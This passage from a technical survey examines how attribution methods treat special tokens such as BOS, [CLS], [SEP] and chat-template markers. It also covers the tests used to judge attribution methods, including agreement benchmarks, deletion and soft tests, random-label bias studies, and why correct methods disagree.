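Dropping BOS and rescaling the word scores gives the cleanest picture, but it hides that the words account for only 40% of the logit. A prompt with scores of 0 for BOS and 7.5 and 2.5 for the words would produce the same picture, even though its words account for the whole logit. Rescaling also works badly with negative scores. In the toy review, the words' contributions of −0.10 and +0.30 would become −50% and 150%.

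Dropping BOS makes more sense when comparing two sets of scores. Suppose one neuron has scores of 6, 3 and 1, and another has 6, 1 and 3, where the first score is for BOS. With BOS included, their cosine similarity is 0.91, so the neurons look nearly identical. Without BOS it is 0.60, which better reflects their different preferences among the words. ADAG groups neurons by this kind of similarity, so a large BOS score for every neuron would make unrelated neurons look alike.

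The groups of neurons that Arora and colleagues found without BOS seem meaningful. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group associated with Dallas and Texas lowered this to 52.7%. However, all their experiments ignored BOS's input credit, so they cannot show how much worse the groups would have been with it.

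The omission matters more for their finding that, after the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens no longer explain a neuron's activation well. The shares in that analysis exclude BOS. If BOS has more than half the credit in a late layer, words with half of the remaining credit account for less than a quarter of the activation.

Showing BOS on a separate line avoids this problem and requires no extra computation. The numbers still add up to the logit, and a reader can see how much of it is attributed to the words. A reader may take "BOS: 60%" to mean that BOS was evidence for this output. For most purposes, showing BOS is still a better default than dropping it, because a short note can correct that misreading, but a reader can't recover the missing 60% from a rescaled chart.

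Treating BOS as a constant addresses the misreading directly. The analyst averages the BOS score over many prompts, reports that average as the model's starting point, and credits BOS only with the deviation from it, which is 0.2 in the example. This works better for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, where a fixed vector could replace the sink's contribution, than for the Qwen models. The deviation can still mislead. If BOS contributed 5 on some prompt instead of its usual 5.8, the 0.8 drop might only mean that the words attracted more attention. The average also has to come from suitable prompts and the same output, since BOS may raise the logit of "the" far more than that of "Austin".

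### Holding the template fixed

Methods that remove tokens can leave the special ones in place. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, which examines whether a model's explanation of an answer depends on the same words as the answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to two Llama 3 models and scored the prompt tokens once for the answer and once for each of five explanations. One of their scoring methods was LIME, which masks many random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs.

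Admoni and colleagues' skip list contains BOS, the header markers, the end-of-turn marker and two formatting symbols. LIME never masks these tokens, and the comparison between answer and explanation leaves out their scores. The researchers reason that such tokens are formatting and do not reflect the content of the question. Leaving them out of the comparison also prevents the problem in the neuron example, where a high BOS score on both sides looks like agreement.

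Holding the template fixed makes the scores describe what the words add to it, as in the toy review with BOS always present. This keeps the prompts similar to those the model was trained on but hides any dependence on the template. If the model answers a question only because an end-of-turn marker follows it, that marker gets no credit.

It is also easy to lose track of which tokens are on such a list. The paper's main text gives punctuation as an example of what it excludes, but according to the appendix, the main experiments kept punctuation. The difference could affect the results because full stops and commas can also be attention sinks.

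### Taking BOS out of the prompt

A more drastic remedy is to run the model without BOS. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* tested this on texts of up to 64 tokens. The percentages below are sink rates, which use Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 and count attention to whichever token comes first.

| Model | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without BOS | Loss with BOS | Loss without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
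| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.7 | 89.4 | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.3 | 79.5 | 3.22 | 3.32 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.5 | 1.9 | 2.44 | 2.39 |

When BOS is removed in the Llama models, the first word becomes the sink, and the sink's credit is harder to recognise on a real word. The sink rate with and without BOS differs almost entirely in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the rate in Llama 3.1 8B is 95.4 in both cases.

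In Mistral, the sink nearly disappears and the loss falls slightly, so removal might work there, at least for short texts. But the scores would describe a prompt format that the model's users don't normally use, and individual predictions can change even when the average loss stays similar.

### Explaining a difference between two logits

Subtracting the rival output's scores cancels the credit that both outputs share. In the example, the score for BOS drops from 6 to 0.5, and A accounts for most of what remains. The subtraction works for LRP, gradient times input and Shapley values, but not for the length of a gradient. Even for those three methods, it works only if no later step changes the scores, such as by setting negative ones to zero.

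The result depends on the choice of rival. If BOS had contributed 2 to the rival instead of 5.5, its score would be 4. B scores zero because it raised both logits equally, so the contrast cannot show that B helped make both outputs likely.

Contrasting two predictions does not always remove the credit given to BOS. In Arras and colleagues' work, ALTI-Logit gave BOS a high score even when explaining the difference between the two verb forms. This is probably because ALTI-Logit divides what a position adds to each logit among the input tokens in the same proportions. Suppose a position adds 9 to the logit of "are" and 4 to that of "is", and ALTI estimates that BOS makes up 40% of the vector at that position. BOS gets 3.6 for "are" and 1.6 for "is", which leaves it with 2.0 after subtraction, still 40% of the difference of 5. The subtraction cancels whatever the position adds to both logits,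 but it cannot correct ALTI's estimate of BOS's share.

The same heatmaps do not show how much the contrast helped AttnLRP, because Arras and colleagues used it for every method. Comparing BOS's share of the credit for a single logit with its share for the difference between two logits would show this and take very little computation.

### Which special tokens carry information about the text?

All these remedies are safer for BOS than for most other special tokens. In an ordinary decoder, the BOS vectors contain nothing from the prompt, so setting BOS aside loses no word's content. [CLS], [SEP] and the markers later in a chat template can attend to words and may pass on information from them.

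Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how far such mixing goes in BERT. For the vector eⱼ at position j in some layer, they computed the share of each input token xᵢ as

share of token i = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

In 408 sentence pairs, the token originally at a position had a median share of 30.6% of the sensitivity there after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share at 30% of positions. Shares of sensitivity do not show whether a token counted for or against anything.

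Most positions drew mainly on nearby words, but [CLS] drew most strongly on the tokens around the first [SEP], especially those immediately before and after it. Brunner and colleagues connect this to BERT's pre-training, in which the model uses [CLS] to predict whether the second text follows the first, so the boundary between the texts is informative. They used BERT before any fine-tuning. In a version fine-tuned on film reviews, [CLS] would presumably draw on different words.

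The layer at which one drops [CLS] therefore matters. Suppose the [CLS] position in the last layer contributes 8 to a logit of 10, and the word positions contribute 2. Dropping [CLS] there discards 80% of the logit. Tracing the 8 back to the input might attribute 7 to words and 1 to the [CLS] embedding, which is the same for every text. Dropping [CLS] at the input would then discard only 10%. LRP and DecompX trace credit back to the input, but a map of last-layer attention does not.

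In *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of research on BERT, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) criticised the habit of excluding special tokens from studies of attention. Some of those studies looked for sentence structure in the attention between words. If part of that structure is in [CLS], failing to find it between the words proves little. Rogers and colleagues added that the functions of special tokens were not yet well understood, and that how much fine-tuned models attend to [CLS] and [SEP] varies by task.

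[SEP] is a harder case than [CLS]. It may gather little information from other tokens in practice, because it mostly attends to [SEP] positions, but it can still matter as a label, as in the model that averages the numbers after [SEP].

Chat template tokens can matter a great deal. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about pills, and traced the computation from the last position before the reply. One group of 51 neurons responded mainly to a single token, apparently the last one in the template. Switching off the group lowered the rate of harmful replies from 28% to zero, and doubling its activity raised the rate to 52%. Arora and colleagues think these neurons handle following instructions in general. An attribution map that left out template tokens would not have revealed them.

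Conversely, an ordinary word at the start of a text can behave much like BOS. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* compared the first position across texts without BOS in Llama 3.1 8B and found that its vectors pointed in almost the same direction after two layers, even though the texts began with different words. Credit assigned to this position in later layers therefore probably has little to do with the first word's meaning, while credit from the first two layers may well reflect it. For a prompt without BOS, it would make sense to report the two parts separately instead of keeping or dropping the word's entire score.

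| Token | Can its vector depend on other tokens? | What one may lose by dropping it in a late layer |
|---|---|---|
| BOS in a decoder | No | A nearly constant contribution |
| First word in a decoder without BOS | No, and its own meaning fades early | Some of the word's own effect |
| [CLS] | Yes | Credit for the words it has gathered |
| [SEP] | Yes, though it mostly attends to [SEP] positions | Usually little, sometimes a label |
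| Later chat markers | Yes | Credit for the question or the instructions |

### Testing whether a token is inert

The amount of attention a token receives does not show whether it carries content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* includes a rule that classes a token as a sink if its total attention is more than τ times the average, and cites a value of 1,000 for τ. Each position gives out one unit of attention, so the average total is 1 and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the text. With τ at 1,000, the rule could never identify a sink in a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens. It also would not distinguish BOS from a full stop that summarises a paragraph.

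A more direct test is to see how much the token's vector changes from prompt to prompt. *BOS Summary* uses a measure called dispersion:

dispersion = (average distance of the vectors from their mean) / (length of their mean)

If a token's vectors have lengths near 100 and differ from their mean by about 1, the dispersion is 0.01, and treating the vector as a constant is reasonable. A high dispersion shows that the vector varies, but not that the variation affects the output. To test whether it does, one could replace the vector with its average and check whether the prediction changes.

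For attention maps, Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the head's output. A value vector in BERT has 64 entries, so with 128 tokens there are at least 64 independent directions in which the weights can change without changing the output, if negative weights are allowed. They subtract the part of the weights that lies in these directions and call the remainder effective attention. The peak of attention to [SEP] in BERT's middle layers disappeared under this measure, which supports the idea that attention to [SEP] had little effect in those layers. For texts of up to 64 tokens, however, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention, so it would not help with a short review.

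It can also distort the credit of the words. In the toy review, each value is a single number, so the calculation is simple:

| | Attention weight | Effective attention | Effect of value on logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.80 | 0.003 | +0.1 |
| "dull" | 0.05 | −0.07 | −2 |
| "funny" | 0.15 | +0.07 | +2 |

BOS now has almost no weight, and the weights still produce a logit of 0.28. But "funny" and "dull" now have weights of equal size, although the head attended three times as much to "funny". Multiplying each weight by its value makes "dull" appear to add 0.14 to the "positive" logit. Effective attention can therefore help show that attention to a special token had little effect on the output, but it should not be used to divide the remaining credit among the words.

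### Changing the model instead

Some designers have tried to remove the need for a sink token. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal that Miller made in 2023 to add a constant c to the denominator of the softmax:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (c + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

The attention weights can then add up to less than 1, so a head can do almost nothing without attending to BOS. A learned sink term works the same way, except that training sets c for each head.

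This would simplify attribution in the toy review. Suppose we remove BOS and set c to 16, so that c takes up the same share of the softmax as BOS did. "Dull" and "funny" keep their weights of 0.05 and 0.15 and their contributions of −0.10 and +0.30, and the logit becomes 0.20. No special token is left to receive credit. The Shapley values are −0.12 and +0.32, and the empty coalition now has a natural payoff of zero.

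The constant still has a large effect. Without it, the two words would share all the attention and the logit would be 1.00. Leave-one-out could attribute this kind of suppression to BOS, but when the suppression comes from a constant in the model, there is no token to attribute it to. The MiniMax experiment also showed that heads can still use the first token when the model has a sink term.

A gate multiplies a head's output by a number that depends on the text, so a gate of 0.2 could reduce the two words' output from 1.00 to 0.20. If a method holds the gate constant, the words again contribute −0.10 and +0.30. If it splits each product equally, as AttnLRP does, half of the 0.20 goes to the gate and from there to whatever controls it. Giving the gate credit may be informative, because a word that opens it did influence the prediction. But someone still has to choose how to divide the credit,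 as with attention weights.

Some image models have extra tokens, called registers, where the sink remains but has a dedicated place. A heatmap of the patches leaves out registers and any credit on them, because they are not part of the picture. In an encoder, registers can attend to every patch, so credit on a register in a late layer needs tracing back, like credit on [CLS].

*What Makes Position Zero Special?* tested two changes that make the sink stronger, both in models trained from scratch. One stops training the BOS position to predict the next token, so it can act purely as a register. The other gives the first position and all later positions separate sets of dimensions in the residual stream. Both did about as well as gated attention on language tasks. A first position that serves only as a sink might be easier to treat as a constant, but this would need testing.

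*BOS Summary* takes the opposite approach and makes BOS useful. In one chosen layer, while the model reads the prompt, BOS may attend to all the tokens after it. All other positions, and BOS itself in every other layer, follow the usual causal mask. Later positions can then get a summary of the prompt by attending to BOS. The method requires no retraining, but users have to choose the layer separately for each model and task.

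The vector at BOS becomes specific to the prompt. The researchers tried to identify which of 500 inputs it came from by comparing it with the average vector of each input's other tokens. At the best layer they succeeded 68% of the time with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% with Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance. Attention to BOS fell in every model they examined, by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL but only 2 in Llama 3.1 8B. Yet the improvement over the next best method was larger in Llama, at 3.6 points in average score on text tasks, than in Qwen3-VL, at 1.4 points in average accuracy on image tasks. The drop in attention to BOS evidently doesn't fully explain the improvement.

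With this change, BOS carries information about the prompt after the chosen layer, so treating it as a constant or dropping it there would discard credit for the prompt. LRP could pass credit from BOS back to the words at that layer, but only if the software applies the altered attention mask. Words early in the prompt can also pick up information about later words by attending to BOS.

The studies of these designs measure attention, activations, loss or task accuracy. None compares token attributions before and after the change, so the designs' effect on attribution is untested. A fall in attention to BOS would not be enough to predict that effect. In *BOS Summary*, for example, BOS might receive less attention but more credit in late layers, because its vector now contains useful information.

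## Which methods do best when tested, and can the tests be trusted?

No attribution method performs best on every model and measure. Researchers usually test attributions by comparing the scores with evidence they can identify in advance, or by removing tokens and measuring the effect. Special tokens complicate both kinds of test.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Subject–verb agreement is useful for testing attribution methods because the subject determines the verb's form, so the relevant evidence is known. Arras and colleagues built a benchmark from about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences, using a parser to identify the subjects. Each sentence has one to four nouns of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and the verb, like "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets is". They applied each method to the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, and counted only sentences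 where the model preferred the correct form.

The benchmark has four measures. The pointing game checks whether the subject is among the two highest-scoring tokens. Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the subject's rank, so ranks of 1, 2 and 4 in three sentences give (1 + ½ + ¼) / 3, or 0.58. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of positive credit that falls on the subject. Per-token accuracy checks the signs of the scores, assuming the subject should have a positive score and every other token a score of zero or less.

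These are the mean reciprocal ranks, where higher is better.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | | | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| CP-LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Plain gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
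| Gradient × input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit is clearly best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama. On BERT-base, the plain gradient leads AttnLRP by only 0.013. The two tie on the pointing game, and AttnLRP puts slightly more of its positive credit on the subject. (ALTI-Logit has no BERT results because it would need a substantial redesign for that architecture.)

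The columns are not directly comparable across model families. GPT-2 and Llama read only the text before the verb, typically eight or nine tokens, while BERT reads the whole sentence, typically 28. Random scores therefore do much better on GPT-2 and Llama, so 0.55 is impressive for BERT-large but less so for GPT-2.

Per-token accuracy was not a useful measure. Gradient times input did best, but its accuracy was close to the 0.50 of random guessing. The measure requires tokens outside the subject to have negative attributions. The plain gradient never produces negative values, so it got all of these tokens wrong and scored 0.04 on BERT. Arras and colleagues concluded that this assumption about signs was inadequate.

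Wrong labels in a test can matter as much as the choice of measure. In their earlier agreement test, Ferrando and colleagues, who introduced ALTI-Logit, labelled the first subject in the sentence as the right answer. In "The editor says the keys are missing", this would be "editor", so a method that correctly picked "keys" would lose points. ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 Small was about 0.60 in that test and is 0.81 with corrected labels.

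Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking of methods reverses between GPT-2 and Llama, since the two architectures have mostly similar components. BOS may be one cause, because ALTI-Logit gives it a lot of credit in Llama. According to its description, the benchmark excludes special tokens when it checks input length, but no such exclusion is mentioned for the token ranking. If BOS is included there, a method that always ranks it first cannot have a mean reciprocal rank above 0.5, however well it orders the words. On Llama 3.2 1B, ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP both put the subject in the top two in 69% of sentences, yet CP-LRP has the lower mean reciprocal rank, which suggests that it more often ranks the subject second, behind another token. Repeating the test without BOS would show how much of AttnLRP's lead is due to including it.

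### Is the subject all that a model should use?

The benchmark relies on the assumption that a model that predicts the right verb form used the subject to do so. The nouns between the subject and the verb make this more likely, because a model that copied the number of the nearest noun would often be wrong. But other words can carry the same information. In "these keys", "these" marks the plural as clearly as "keys" does. In "The key and the lock are missing", the verb is plural because of "and", but a parser usually marks a single noun as the subject. BERT can also use the words after the verb, so in "are heavy objects" it can infer the plural from "objects".

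A model may also favour one verb form by default. About two thirds of the sentences need a plural verb, so a preference for plurals would often produce the right answer. If that preference came from the constant contribution of BOS, crediting BOS would be faithful, but the benchmark would count it as an error. A high score is therefore good evidence that a method can find the subject, and somewhat weaker evidence that it describes the model correctly. Arras and colleagues suggest adding synthetic tasks, because such tasks allow more control over which cues a model can use.

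### Deletion tests and unfamiliar text

Deletion tests don't need labels showing which tokens matter. The toolkit *ferret* (2022) includes comprehensiveness and its counterpart, sufficiency, which is the drop in the predicted probability when only the top-ranked tokens are kept, so lower is better. *ferret* also measures the rank correlation between a method's scores and leave-one-out scores. This treats leave-one-out as the standard, although leave-one-out ranked tokens poorly on long reviews in tests by You and colleagues.

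Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both depend on how the model handles texts with words removed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, question attribution methods themselves, but the tests also have weaknesses. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly improved a model's scores on both measures without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary texts. They exploited the differences in appearance between the full text, the extracted explanation and the text left after removing it. A classifier that could recognise which of the three it was reading could stay confident on the extracted words and become unsure on the remaining text. The explanation would then seem excellent, even though nothing had changed for any real review.

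The choice of replacement token can also bias a test toward particular attributions. Kim and colleagues found that leave-one-out with padding tokens gave high scores to punctuation and the word "to". If padding in those positions strongly changes the model's output, a deletion test that uses padding may give better scores to methods that highlight those tokens.

### Matching the amount of text that remains

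"Soft" tests, which Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, try to avoid the abrupt removal of whole groups of tokens. They treat a token's score s, between 0 and 1, as a probability. To measure sufficiency, one keeps each token's embedding with probability s and otherwise sets it to zero. To measure comprehensiveness, one removes it with probability s. The two measures are

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

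Soft-NC = D_remove / D₀

where each D is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the original and the altered text, and D₀ is that distance when all embeddings are zero. If zeroing everything gives a distance of 0.8 and keeping the high-scoring tokens gives 0.6, Soft-NS is 0.25.

The scores determine how many tokens remain as well as which ones. Scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 keep 1.4 tokens on average. Squaring them gives 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04, which rank the tokens the same way but keep only 0.84 tokens on average. The first set would probably get a better Soft-NS just because it keeps more of the text.

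Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π:

(1/m) × Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. In the example, α = 2 brings the first set down to the average of the second, 0.28, and the two methods then get the same result, as they should. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

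The table shows the effect on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. Value zeroing measures what happens when a token's value vectors are set to zero. The last two columns use different scales, so only the methods' rankings can be compared across them.

| Method | Words kept on average | Original Soft-NS | Controlled Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
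| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Raw attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Under the original measure, random scores beat every established method because they kept about four times as many words as most of those methods. When the number of words kept is controlled, random scores come last, and raw attention and value zeroing move from the bottom to the top. The original Soft-NC is less affected by this problem, since random scores got 0.005 on it, about the same as the established methods.

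These results cast doubt on comparisons that use the uncorrected measures. Pramanik and colleagues used them to test HETA, whose lead on Soft-NC could come partly from its larger average scores, which remove more of the text. They also ran five deletion and insertion tests that depend only on the order of the scores, and HETA came first on all of them. Soft-NC can also exceed 1, which happens when a partly masked text changes the output more than an all-zero input does. This makes the all-zero input an odd reference point for judging explanations.

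No method is clearly best after the correction. On Llama 3.1 70B, raw attention had the best average on tests that keep tokens, and Grad-ELLM narrowly beat it on tests that remove them, 0.420 to 0.416. Random scores got 0.377 on the removal tests, beating Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. In the curves for short film reviews, the methods beat random scores only when π was above about one half. Huang and Chan are unsure whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the most important tokens in the wrong order.

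Ordinary deletion on the same models gives yet another ranking. When Huang and Chan counted how often removing top-ranked tokens flipped the answer, value zeroing did best on Llama 3.1 8B and raw attention did best on Mistral 7B.

They also ran the soft tests with the attention weights frozen at their original values. On Llama 3.1 8B, Grad-ELLM then lost its lead on the token-removal test and fell behind raw attention and the other gradient methods. Freezing the weights can change the sign of a sink's measured effect. In the toy review, removing BOS lowers the logit by 0.08 if the other weights are frozen but raises it by 0.72 if they can rescale. Tests with frozen weights therefore favour methods like CP-LRP, while tests that let the weights rescale favour methods like leave-one-out.

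The size of the scores can affect a method's test result even when the ranking of the tokens stays the same. Yuan and colleagues used two measures. RISE depends only on how the scores rank the tokens, while MAS also penalises any mismatch between a group of tokens' share of the credit and its effect. If restoring a group with 90% of the credit recovers only 60% of the response, the RISE value at that step is 0.6 and the MAS value is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. When tokens were restored in order of their scores, AttnLRP beat rollout on all six sets of visual questions under RISE, but rollout won on five and tied on the sixth under MAS.

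### May the test mask special tokens?

A deletion test also needs a rule for special tokens. Removing BOS from Barbero and colleagues' small model cut the typical probability of the correct next token by a factor of about 130. If a test may mask BOS in a model that depends on it, a method that ranks BOS first would get a large drop at the first step, however badly it ordered the words.

Suppose a good ranking of the words has an AOPC of 0.43. Another method ranks BOS first, and masking BOS breaks the model, so the probability falls at once from 0.90 to 0.05 and stays there. That method's AOPC is 0.85, much higher than that of the good ranking, although its result shows only that the model needs its usual first token.

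Suppose instead that BOS cannot be masked. One method gives it no credit, another gives it 90%, and both rank the words in the same order. Both methods will get the same AOPC of 0.43, so the test cannot show whether the 90% was correct. MAS could not show this either if it computed shares of credit from the maskable tokens alone.

For encoders, the effect of hiding a special token depends on how the test hides it. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* found that a BERT sentiment classifier could do without [CLS] and [SEP] as inputs, but that their vectors inside the model were the most important. BERT can apparently infer the markers in later layers. Replacing their embeddings may therefore have little effect on performance, while blocking attention to them throughout the model could seriously reduce it. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025), which ranks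 image patches by where attention would eventually settle, removes tokens by setting the attention they receive to zero. It leaves [CLS] and registers in place because masking them causes "a massive drop in performance" that makes comparisons less useful.

Other protocols differ, and many have no stated rule for special tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) hides context tokens with an attention mask, which keeps the other tokens in their original positions, but its description includes no exception for special tokens. *DecompX* (2023) masks a percentage of the tokens and defines its AOPC without such an exception, as do Azarkhalili and Libbrecht.

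| Work | How the test hides a token | Stated rule for special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Blurred image regions, padding for words | Chat-template tokens stay |
| *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* | Attention to the token set to zero | [CLS] and registers stay |
| Liang and colleagues | End-of-text tokens | Only "eligible" input positions may change |
| *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* | Attention mask | None in the masking procedure |
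| Huang and Chan | Zero vectors | None |
| Wu and Ong | Word deletion | None |

Liang and colleagues define an eligible position as one in the task's "attribution and deletion domain". This excludes some positions, but the definition alone doesn't show whether BOS is one of them. Their test also replaces tokens with special tokens, so the prompt fills with special tokens as the test goes on.

The missing rule could matter in these tests. Huang and Chan add the header for the assistant's reply to every Llama prompt because the model might otherwise answer in the wrong format. If the tests can mask that header, a method could score well by finding the tokens that control the answer's format.

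Whether the test could delete special tokens could also affect how one reads Wu and Ong's finding that tracing attention through BERT did little better than random deletion. Attention tracing tends to give [CLS] and [SEP] high scores. If the test could delete these tokens and doing so changed little, the poor result may partly reflect those first deletions rather than the method's ranking of the words. If the test could not delete them, that ranking was close to random.

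### A test with nothing to find

Another way to test a method is to apply it to a model trained on texts that contain no evidence for their labels. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on artificial sequences with random labels. In one dataset, every text was a random sequence of 20 full stops and commas. With nothing useful to learn, the models performed at about chance level. Over many texts, a method's top-scoring token should then fall equally often on each position, and neither punctuation mark should have an advantage.

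Kamp and colleagues tested six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, and the last two multiplied by the input. They trained ten copies of each model from different random starting points. For each method, they measured the distance between the actual distribution of top-scoring tokens and an even one, where 0 means no preference. These are the distances for the sequences of full stops and commas:

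| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token, BERT | Token, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The plain gradient had by far the strongest position bias, a tendency to favour certain positions. On ModernBERT, its top score fell mostly on the first token. Integrated Gradients was more even across positions, but on ModernBERT it favoured full stops over commas. Across all three artificial datasets, ModernBERT tended to show less position bias than BERT but more lexical bias, a tendency to favour particular tokens.

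Comprehensiveness and sufficiency detected none of this. On the dataset where Kamp and colleagues checked them, both were close to zero for nearly every method, because a model that has learned nothing gives about the same answer whatever is removed from its input. The researchers accept that these measures are unsuitable for such models.

The next experiment used a task that the models could learn, detecting statements about cause and effect, with F1 scores above 0.98. Each positive text consisted of three causal sentences and appeared in all six possible orders. Even if one sentence had the strongest signal, it would appear equally often in each position, so an unbiased method should not favour any position. The methods tended to pick the last sentence for BERT, especially in texts without causal statements, while their position preferences were usually weaker for ModernBERT.

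Kamp and colleagues conclude that the bias probably comes from the methods and not the models, which seems too strong. A model trained on random labels still has small differences in its output, and those differences have causes. If the output really is most sensitive to the first token, the plain gradient correctly identifies it. Disagreement between methods on the same model shows that they measure different things, but not which is wrong. The researchers also discarded the scores of [CLS] and [SEP] before choosing the top token, so their results do not show how much credit these markers received.

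They also found that the method that differed most from the others usually had the strongest bias. This partly follows from arithmetic, because if five methods are close to an even distribution and one is far from it, that one is also far from the other five.

### Why correct methods disagree

Methods can disagree without any error in their calculations because they measure different quantities. The toy review shows this on a small scale:

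| Method | What it measures | BOS | "dull" | "funny" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Share of attention received | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| CP-LRP | Direct contribution, attention held fixed | +0.08 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| Gradient × input | Slope at the full review, extended to zero | −0.32 | −0.10 | +0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | Average slope from zeros to the review | −0.11 | −0.33 | +0.71 |
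| Leave-one-out | Effect of removing the token from the full review | −0.72 | −0.12 | +0.30 |
| Shapley value | Average effect over all subsets | −0.14 | −0.89 | +1.32 |

All the signed methods score "funny" as evidence for the prediction and "dull" as evidence against it. The sign of the BOS score varies among them, and BOS has the largest absolute score only under leave-one-out and raw attention.

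*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods all fit a simple model to the real one, but over different sets of altered inputs and with different measures of error. The plain gradient describes tiny changes to the input, while KernelSHAP describes inputs with some features switched off. A fit that is accurate for one set of inputs can be poor for another, and the paper proves that no method is best for all sets. In its experiments, LIME, KernelSHAP, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when features were switched on or off, and plain gradients did best for small continuous changes. A deletion test switches tokens off, so it favours methods designed for that kind of change.

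*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces disagreements between attributions to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the path from baseline to input, and the rule for passing credit through a network. Changing one of these choices can be enough to cause a disagreement. For example, CP-LRP and AttnLRP differ in how they pass credit through attention, and Integrated Gradients gives the words different scores when BOS stays in the baseline.

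Different ways of summarizing the same attention weights can give almost unrelated scores. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines whether open language models can stand in for closed ones, compared the average, the maximum and rollout as ways of combining weights across a model. The average and the maximum agreed fairly well, with an r² between about 0.67 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. Rollout's r² with either was at most 0.054. But rollout scores from different models agreed well with each other, with a median r² of 0.86. Agreement between models on one method's scores therefore doesn't guarantee that another reasonable method would give similar scores.

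Nor do good mathematical properties settle which scores to trust. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that methods satisfying both completeness and linearity, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. (Linearity means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores.)

An attribution method can satisfy completeness without showing how a function responds to small changes in its input. For example, f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives the input x = 1 a score of 1 for both functions. But if x increases slightly beyond 1, f rises and g falls. Running each function once more, at a slightly larger x, would show this difference. For real models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, because repeated runs of the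 model may then work better than a complex attribution method.
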